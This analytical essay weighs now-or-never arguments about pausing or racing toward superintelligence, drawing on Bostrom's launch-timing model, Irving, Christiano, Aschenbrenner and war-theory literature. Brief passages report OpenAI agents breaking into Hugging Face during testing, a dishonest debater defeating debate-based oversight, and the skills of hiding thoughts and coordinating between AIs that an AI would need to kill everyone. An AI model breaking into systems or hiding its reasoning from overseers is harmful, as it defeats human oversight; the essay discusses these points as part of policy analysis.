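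If nobody reaches an agreement in time, one set of rulers or values could become permanent, which is called lock-in. Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could change their minds, but a regime with AI soldiers could copy their loyalty exactly, forever. The first to settle a star system might also hold it indefinitely, if star systems are easier to defend than to attack. These arguments show how premise 3, that the chance doesn't come back, could be true, but they rely on technology that doesn't exist yet. Even a regime with perfectly loyal soldiers could fall to foreign enemies or quarrels among its leaders.

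People trying to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could enforce treaties so strictly that countries would remain bound even after both sides regretted them. If governments hurriedly wrote a global constitution to prevent concentration of power, they might make their own mistakes permanent. So the threat of lock-in is a reason to start negotiating early, but not to accept the first terms available.

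### When politicians are paying attention

A window can also close because politicians turn to something else. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly act on problems they have neglected for years. In his account, problems, proposals and political events mostly develop separately. When they come together, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal ready can attach it to a problem that has public attention. The window usually closes quickly, because the crisis leaves the news, a sympathetic official loses office, or politicians decide they have dealt with the matter.

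*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew public attention to AI safety. The resignation made politicians more willing to listen to people who had been warning about AI, although it didn't make AI any more dangerous.

The campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, an accident serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) uses the ozone layer as a precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy it, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. This suggests that countries can agree quickly, but they did so only after a visible warning, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases. It is unclear what would substitute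 for superintelligence, although less capable AI might provide many of the same benefits.

Unlike control over AI, political attention tends to return after it is lost, since there will be another scandal or election. Losing attention is therefore grounds for a now-or-never argument only if AI advances so quickly that attention would return too late, for example if politicians lose interest for three years and an intelligence explosion begins in two.

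Kingdon's account supports preparing a good proposal in advance rather than passing whatever is available while people are worried. A weak law may do more harm than no law if it convinces politicians that the problem is solved.

### Visibility, a pause or a prohibition

Chan and colleagues mostly ask for preparation. Besides the company reports mentioned earlier, they suggest outside audits, war games and work on how to verify an international agreement. To accept these proposals, we only need to believe that an intelligence explosion is reasonably possible and that the preparations take longer than the warning we would get. If the alarm is false, we will have wasted some money and paperwork. As the arithmetic of small first steps suggests, even a fairly low probability is enough to justify preparing.

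They also want governments to consider stronger powers, such as limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow and ways to pause particular work in a data centre. Emergency powers are easy to abuse. The paper gives the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite.

The paper recommends weighing this danger when designing the powers, and setting up legal checks on how governments themselves use AI. Another answer, based on the veil of ignorance, is to write the rules early, because it is harder for legislators to favour anyone before they know which companies the rules will hurt. This doesn't guarantee that a later government will use the powers fairly or give them up afterwards.

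Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

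His reasoning is that a company can slow down only if nobody can steal its work. Suppose its models begin to misbehave in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If China has already copied them, stopping would hand China the lead. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice the trouble in time. The pause he wants is therefore meant to preserve the option of pausing later. It rests on several claims that Chan and colleagues don't need:

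- An explosion could start before companies would otherwise have fixed their security.
- Better security would actually stop a determined government.
- Companies would use the pause to improve their security and not just wait it out.

The argument for a pause also depends on rivals not gaining more during the pause than it is worth. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, which gives him unusual influence over one of the companies he wants to pause, although he gave the interview as a private citizen.

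In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban. His earlier article for *Time* bases the case on two claims: nobody knows how to control AI far more competent than people, and many experts expect such AI within five years. Even if both are true, a ban would work only if governments could define superintelligence before anyone built it, detect secret attempts to build it, and get every country capable of building it to comply. The case for a ban also requires that no milder measure would be enough. If reporting rules or a short pause would keep the window open, it would make more sense to try those first.

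Companies and their critics disagree about how much time is needed. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. But Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead.

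Opponents of a pause can also make a now-or-never argument. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, warns that investment would collapse during a pause and be very hard to restart. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares this reasoning to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable.

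Grace seems right about "never". Investors might stay away for years, but the existing models, chips and published research would remain, and the post itself predicts that computers will keep improving. A long delay would still be a large loss.

### Whether we would learn anything by waiting

Premise 5 holds that we would lose more by waiting than we would gain from what we learned. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) defends this premise by arguing that the answers will come too late. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The 50% is a rough figure that reflects several basic disputes about AI, and Irving doesn't expect anyone to resolve them while there is still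 time to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

If he is right, waiting for answers has almost no option value, and we should act at once if acting is a good bet given what we know today. The 50% figure doesn't show whether a pause is a good bet, because it measures the danger and not how much a pause would reduce it. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which would justify large sacrifices. But if a pause let less careful developers take the lead and raised the risk by a point, it would lead to 80 million more deaths on average. So the case for a pause depends heavily on whether it would make us safer at all.

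In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Irving explained why he expects so little from the evidence. All of it comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways, and their behaviour may change abruptly once they become stronger. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems.

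His other example concerns a method for supervising AI in which two models debate and a person picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI tried this with human debaters arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The researchers had fixed several earlier flaws, but not this one. A superintelligence could presumably produce much more complicated arguments.

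According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving's essay lists four skills that AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts and coordinating plans with other AIs. Researchers can test existing models for these, although a model that hides its thoughts is harder to test. It is far harder to find out in advance what goals a much more capable system would use these skills for. Irving's argument is strongest on that question and weaker on practical ones, such as whether AI research needs ever larger experiments, which company records could help answer within months.

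It is also unclear which choice counts as waiting. Building superintelligence may be the irreversible step, like developing Arrow and Fisher's wilderness. If so, pausing counts as waiting, and option value favours it. Irving objects to waiting for answers while companies keep building, but he doesn't think research is useless. He co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies superintelligence through mathematical theory and small experiments, and he hopes to get some answers even if only two or three years remain.

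A pause would stop AI companies from learning the way they prefer, by studying models as close to superintelligence as they can build. Irving and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable, while Irving expected a sudden change, possibly for the worse. A pause cuts off the most useful evidence if Amodei is right, but if Irving is, that evidence may be misleading just when people rely on it most.

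Irving's argument creates a problem for his own proposal, because if we can't settle whether AI is dangerous, it's hard to see how we would know that a pause can safely end. In reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that ends if no others join. That gives a company a rule for when to give up, but if every company did join, they would still need a test for when to start again. Christiano's condition is easier to check, because a company can hire people to try to steal its models.

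### Whether a pause now would come too early

A pause can also be too early. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), one participant objects, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Public support might run out before the dangerous period begins. Safety researchers would spend the pause studying models that may soon be obsolete, which is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause and train much larger models as soon as it ended.

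When 80,000 Hours asked Irving for the right time to slow down, he answered "now", and said a careful analysis would probably put it in the past. He thinks we are already so close that there is no point in trying to pick the exact moment. Everything may be lost if a pause starts a week late, while starting it a year early loses a year of progress.

This is a good reply if governments can extend or repeat a pause. But if the public will tolerate only one two-year pause, starting a year too early wastes half of it. Advocates of an immediate pause therefore need to show either that support would last or that even an early pause would achieve something.

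Christiano's proposal does better on the second point. Companies can improve their security without studying stronger models, and they need to finish before those models arrive. The objection is more serious for a pause meant to give alignment researchers time, although Irving's theoretical work doesn't depend on the newest models either.

Pausing early may do less harm than it seems. According to Reed, who interviewed him, Irving thinks society could spend years learning to use existing models, so a pause in training new ones wouldn't stop economic growth. Irving also thinks that fewer than ten company and political leaders could slow development substantially if they agreed. That would make a pause quicker to arrange than most treaties, but also fragile, since any one of them could end it.

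In Patel's debate, one main speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and the other, Ege Erdil, puts it at about 20%. They agree that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. The difference hardly matters for preparations that take little money or effort. It matters much more for a pause that society can manage only once, because by Erdil's estimate a pause today has an 80% chance of ending well before it is needed.

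### Whether our time is special

Some safety advocates make a larger claim, that people alive now have more influence over the long-term future than anyone before or after them. This is the "hinge of history" hypothesis. William MacAskill doubted it in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), before he wrote about preparing for an intelligence explosion. He calls one time more influential than another if a person who cares about the long-term future would rather give resources to like-minded people living in the first time than in the second, for them to use directly.

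MacAskill gives two arguments for doubting that ours is the most influential century. First, if humanity lasts for a million centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million before we look at any evidence, so we would need extraordinarily strong evidence to believe it. Second, people's knowledge of how to influence the future has grown over time. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave money to us, and we may be in the same position relative to our descendants.

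Andreas Mogensen's reply, *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. The argument about knowledge also has a simpler problem. Our descendants will probably know more than we do, but that won't help if the window has closed and the decision has already been made.

The hinge debate matters a great deal to a foundation deciding whether to spend its money now or save it for the next century, but Christiano's argument for a pause doesn't depend on it. Governments can have good reason to act on AI this year even if some later century turns out to matter more, just as Porter's doctor can have good reason to start the drug today without believing that today is the most important day in the patient's life.

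In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), David Thorstad raises a different problem, this time for the common argument that preventing extinction this century is enormously valuable because it saves all the centuries to come. If every century carries the same risk of extinction, making this one completely safe adds just one century's worth of value on average, however high or low the risk is. With a 20% risk per century, humanity will probably not last long, and the future contains an average of four centuries' worth of value. Removing all the risk from this century raises that to five. With a 1% risk per century, the average rises from 99 to 100.

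The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. The idea that the danger is temporary is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, and anyone who justifies urgent action by the vast future at stake seems to need something like it. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for it weak, such as the hope that richer societies will spend more on safety or that settlements in space will protect humanity.

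Safety advocates can reply that well-controlled superintelligence would itself make later centuries safe. That is possible, but it would require lock-in strong enough to preserve a good outcome for thousands of years, and we have little evidence that lock-in would be that strong.

Irving's warning that everyone may die matters even without counting those later centuries, because preventing the deaths of eight billion people would justify large sacrifices. But anyone who bases the case for a pause on people alive today also has to count those who would die waiting for treatments that faster AI progress could have brought them.

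## The argument that every day of delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would let people die who could have been saved. Accelerationists use this argument against pauses and regulation, sometimes as though the chance to save anyone were about to disappear. How much delay the argument rules out depends on whose deaths we count and how quickly AI is becoming safer.

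### From future people to people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the argument, about people who might live in the distant future, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that with very advanced technology, an enormous population could live happily around other stars, and that each year we delay settling there means a year of those lives is lost. On plausible assumptions, he wrote, the loss is extremely large. He still concluded that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible should put safety ahead of speed, because what matters most is whether humanity ever settles other stars.

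If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a thousand-year delay would waste a millionth of that time, while extinction would waste all of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

Andreessen's manifesto, written twenty years later, is about ordinary deaths and keeps only the half of the argument that favours speed. In a passage reprinted by TechRadar, he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He writes that preventing an AI from existing makes the deaths it would have averted "a form of murder". A reply in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

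Both questions are fair. Software that stops cars from crashing doesn't have to be superintelligent, so a pause in training the largest models need not delay it. Accelerationists can reply that a cure for ageing probably does require much more capable AI. The risk that AI might end lives presents a choice like the one regulators face with every new drug. Each month of trials means more deaths if the drug works and fewer if it turns out to be poisonous, so nobody can tell whether the trials are too long by counting only the deaths from delay. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delaying AI, but Bostrom has since tried to count the deaths AI might cause as well.

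### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery today but will die of the disease before long without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than the common one to Russian roulette, which he rejects.

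He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

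(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.029

*x* < 0.97

On these assumptions, people would gain from a launch even if the risk of death were just under 97%. The figure is so high mostly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

The figure is also high because the choice doesn't include launching later. Pindyck's widget factory was worth building immediately if the firm could never build it afterwards, but worth postponing if it could. Bostrom goes on to add the option of launching later.

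### When the risk falls with time

In the fuller model, safety research makes a launch less risky each year, but people keep dying while they wait. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where

- *p*₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone,
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year),
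- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40,
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. These are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
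| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the results found the mistake and reported it in a comment on the paper's forum version.

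In the model, if the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 18.6%. A launch today would give the average person an expected 700 more years, half of the 1,400 that a successful launch would give. Waiting raises this to about 910. During the wait, 21% of the people alive today die, but the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch still rises from 50% to 64%.

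Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, a few years are enough to remove most of it. If it hardly falls, people die during the wait and the launch becomes little safer. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the formula gives no wait. So a person who thinks alignment research is making almost no progress would, on this model, have a reason to launch early, unless the risk is so high that it's better never to launch.

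Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simpler rule, that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety, meaning the chance that the launch goes well, equals the background hazard. In our example, the first year of waiting raises that chance from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, while about 2.5% of people die. The tenth year raises it from 80.6% to 82.6%, a gain of 2.4%, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

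Binder's own model is about our survival as a species, so the background hazard is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. With the same AI risk, falling at the same speed, we should then wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. The wait is 38 years instead of 9 only because we are counting human extinction rather than individual deaths.

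### How far the answer moves

Many people value benefits less the further off they are. If we discount future years of life at 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest tolerable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. For a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's advice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Discounting matters less when safety improves quickly. In our example, it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

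If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Bostrom then allows for people valuing an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, and the wait rises to 8.4 years.

The death rate makes a bigger difference. A toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. The model has 2.5% of people dying every year, about three times as many. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. If we use 0.8% in Binder's rule, the wait in our example doubles to about 19 years, although the ageing of today's population would shorten that somewhat. So the daily death toll used in the argument supports a longer delay than the model does.

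Even the 170,000 figure is an upper limit on the number of deaths a day's delay would cause, because it assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, with no time needed for clinical trials or manufacturing the treatments.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, is five years away. The risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, just long enough to cover both periods of faster progress. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately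 and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to be swift rests on weak assumptions. In the model, researchers make the same burst of progress even if they have had five fewer years to prepare for it. The model also treats a finished system as harmless until somebody launches it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. If a system can do serious damage while researchers are studying it, they should do more of the safety work before it exists.

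In another version of the model, researchers test the system and decide what to do as results come in. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results justify launching sooner. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date, which is another example of option value.

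### A price for waiting is not a deadline

As with the dripping tap described earlier, society as a whole faces no deadline in this model, though far more is at stake. In our example, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years. Launching after 5 years or after 15 would each give the average person about 875 years instead of 910, a loss of less than 4%. If society misses the best date, it can still launch the following year, with a slightly safer system and fewer people alive to benefit.

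The now-or-never argument does hold for a person near death, who could die before a later launch. Under the formula, a patient with five years to live should choose to launch today at any risk below 65%. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years in our example. Even that is probably too short for the young, because a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying is already as low as the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Such a person would have less than a 1% chance of dying during a decade's delay, so they have almost no reason to hurry.

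A government deciding for both of them has to add up the losses. At 170,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay could mean 620 million deaths. But because these deaths occur at a steady rate, we can compare the number in any period of delay with how much that delay reduces the risk from AI. If we care only about how many living people survive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A week of extra testing needs to reduce it by only about one in 6,700. An accelerationist who opposes that week therefore has to argue that the tests are nearly useless, and can't just point to the people who will die during it.

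An accelerationist can also name a mechanism that would make the loss from delay permanent rather than steady. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end because leaders could keep postponing the launch, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greater if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. A war or a pandemic could also destroy civilization before anyone launches. Either possibility would supply the missing premise 3, but an accelerationist needs evidence that it is likely, and the daily death toll doesn't provide it.

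### Future people, consent and who benefits

Most of the paper's critics object that it leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström finds this strange because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. He calls the restriction a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can make a case for rushing and then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

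Bostrom says as much in his replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others, and he considers it normal in philosophy to study one view at a time. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but it works less well for the paper's conclusion, which states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained about that sentence in particular. He also pointed out that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. If five generations in a row each accepted a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 33% chance of surviving all five.

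People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. Jan Kulveit, who researches AI safety, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives is a reason for speed as well as caution. His answer covers living relatives but not a wish for humanity to continue. Another reader doubted that this wish is strong. Birth rates are falling, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who were simply asked about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad.

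Even a weak concern for future people makes the best wait before launch much longer. The reader who found the misprint recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for a purely selfish person is 8 months. A person who makes the sacrifice waits 11 years and can still expect to live about 1,000 years after that. The risk of extinction is about 6% after 11 years, compared with 19% after 8 months. With the sacrifice included, immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's first table of delays, though the extra wait is pointless where safety research achieves nothing.

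Häggström also criticises the paper for saying nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a surgical patient also makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. But a patient who consents to surgery risks only their own life, while a launch would impose the same risk on a dying patient who wants it today and a 20-year-old who would rather wait. The comparison with surgery doesn't show how to settle that disagreement.

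In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral views do, therefore favors launching sooner. This assumes that they would receive the benefits. Anyone who couldn't get the new treatments would share the risk of death without the reward. One forum reader feared something worse than death, that AI might obey a few powerful people and leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculations include no outcome worse than death, and adding one would lower the risk worth taking.

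Superintelligence may also not be the only way to lengthen lives. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if we became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends on it. Another favoured preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in research on ageing would be a better way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. Both safety advocates and accelerationists could support funding that research as a reversible first step, since it saves lives whichever of them is right about AI.

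### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could be worse than none. Development might move to secret projects or less careful countries. If a government exempted its military, more of the work might go into weapons, with less public oversight. Campaigners whose warnings didn't come true could lose credibility before the real danger arrived, and the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban could outlast the emergency and be turned against the public. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list shows what the designers of a pause should guard against but not whether a pause would do more harm than good.

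The risks of a pause depend on who carries it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to outlive its purpose. An international ban leaves fewer places for development to continue, which makes it more effective but more likely to become permanent. The United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

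Bostrom worries least about the shortest type of pause, which can last only as long as the leading developer's lead. He estimates that lead at a few months, while the best delay in our example is more than nine years.

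## The argument that a rival will get there first

People who make the race argument worry that even a pause of a few months would let a rival catch up. If a rival has the same goal and whoever reaches it first stays ahead for good, a country that slows down may lose its only chance to be first.

### The steps of the argument

1. A rival is trying to build the same technology.
2. Whoever builds it first gains an advantage that lasts.
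3. Slowing down hands that advantage to the rival.
4. So restraint has to wait until we have won.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains the best-known version of this argument. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. His example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were used.

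Aschenbrenner didn't think China was close in 2024, but he expected it to catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his warning that the failure to protect AI research would be "irreversible soon", because key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and the forecast is hard to check because outsiders can't tell what spies have taken. But Amodei still puts American companies ahead of Chinese ones, and Christiano still thinks better security is worth a pause, so "irreversible" looks too strong. Aschenbrenner also runs an investment firm that bets on advanced AI.

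The US government adopted the language of a race in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. It opens with a statement from President Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan later says that the United States already leads in data centres, chips and models, and should turn this lead into an "enduring global alliance" that uses American technology.

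This race differs from Aschenbrenner's because a country can lose customers for its chips one year and win them back the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody talks of a GDP race. For Aschenbrenner, the finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Without such a finish line, a country that falls behind is worse off but can still catch up.

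Officials and companies were still making the argument in late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that America was ahead of China and would stay there. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Democrats also see a contest. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, calls technology the "central front" in competition with China in *The Tech High Ground* (2026).

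Trump treats America's lead as something to protect, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that America can slow down without falling behind. If a country should hurry whether it is ahead or behind, the argument for hurrying doesn't depend on the size of its lead.

### Why a weakening state may fight now

Scholars of war have studied closing windows for decades. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) distinguishes windows of opportunity, which are fading chances to attack, from windows of vulnerability, which are growing dangers of being attacked. A state that expects to weaken may prefer war now to war later on worse terms, and it has less time for diplomacy.

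War destroys things both sides value, so it's not obvious why they don't make a deal instead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that a deal can fail because a rising state can't bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger country has a 70% chance of winning this year but only 30% next year. Fighting now is worth 60 to it. If it waits, its rival could expect 60 from a war next year and so would concede at most 40.

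Both would prefer a deal in which the rival promises to take only 35 next year. The stronger country would get 65 instead of 60, and the rival would get 35 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war now. But next year the rival could do better by breaking its promise, and no court could stop it, so the stronger country attacks now.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this happens only when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. In our example, the shift is worth 40 and the war costs the two countries 20 between them. If the stronger country's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 60%, the rival would concede up to 70 next year, and waiting would be better. If a war cost each country more than half of what was at stake, no shift would be large enough to justify war. Nuclear war would cost far more than that in almost any dispute.

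Superintelligence could change this if it let one country disarm another. The country losing the race would have a reason to attack while it could, and the country ahead couldn't prove that it would never use its power. Racing for protection may therefore provoke a war. Rendall and colleagues think a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would become more dangerous. They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres is extremely risky. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

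In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states behave as the theory predicts, and found that leaders often let good opportunities pass. Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. It went to war in 1914, in a worse position, when its generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviets. A closing window can make leaders more willing to fight, but they usually need a political reason as well.

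### Whether China is racing

The first premise of the race argument is that a rival is trying to build the same technology. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined whether China was racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for this in Chinese leaders' public statements or in the available evidence on investment. He concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

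Chinese leaders think AI is important, but their stated goals don't show that they are trying to build superintelligence first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, reads this as a contest for national survival. But the official report of the 2025 meeting has a headline about self-reliance and practical applications, and in August 2025 China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. These are the goals of a government that wants its factories and offices to use AI and doesn't want to depend on American chips.

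Some Chinese companies do have that ambition. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive calls artificial general intelligence the company's main objective. The government could also be hiding a project, since it makes policy largely in private. Still, a race would be hard to hide completely. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that researchers still moved between countries, that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, and that developers were publishing many of their best models for anyone to download. A government that expected a decisive weapon from this work would probably change all three. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

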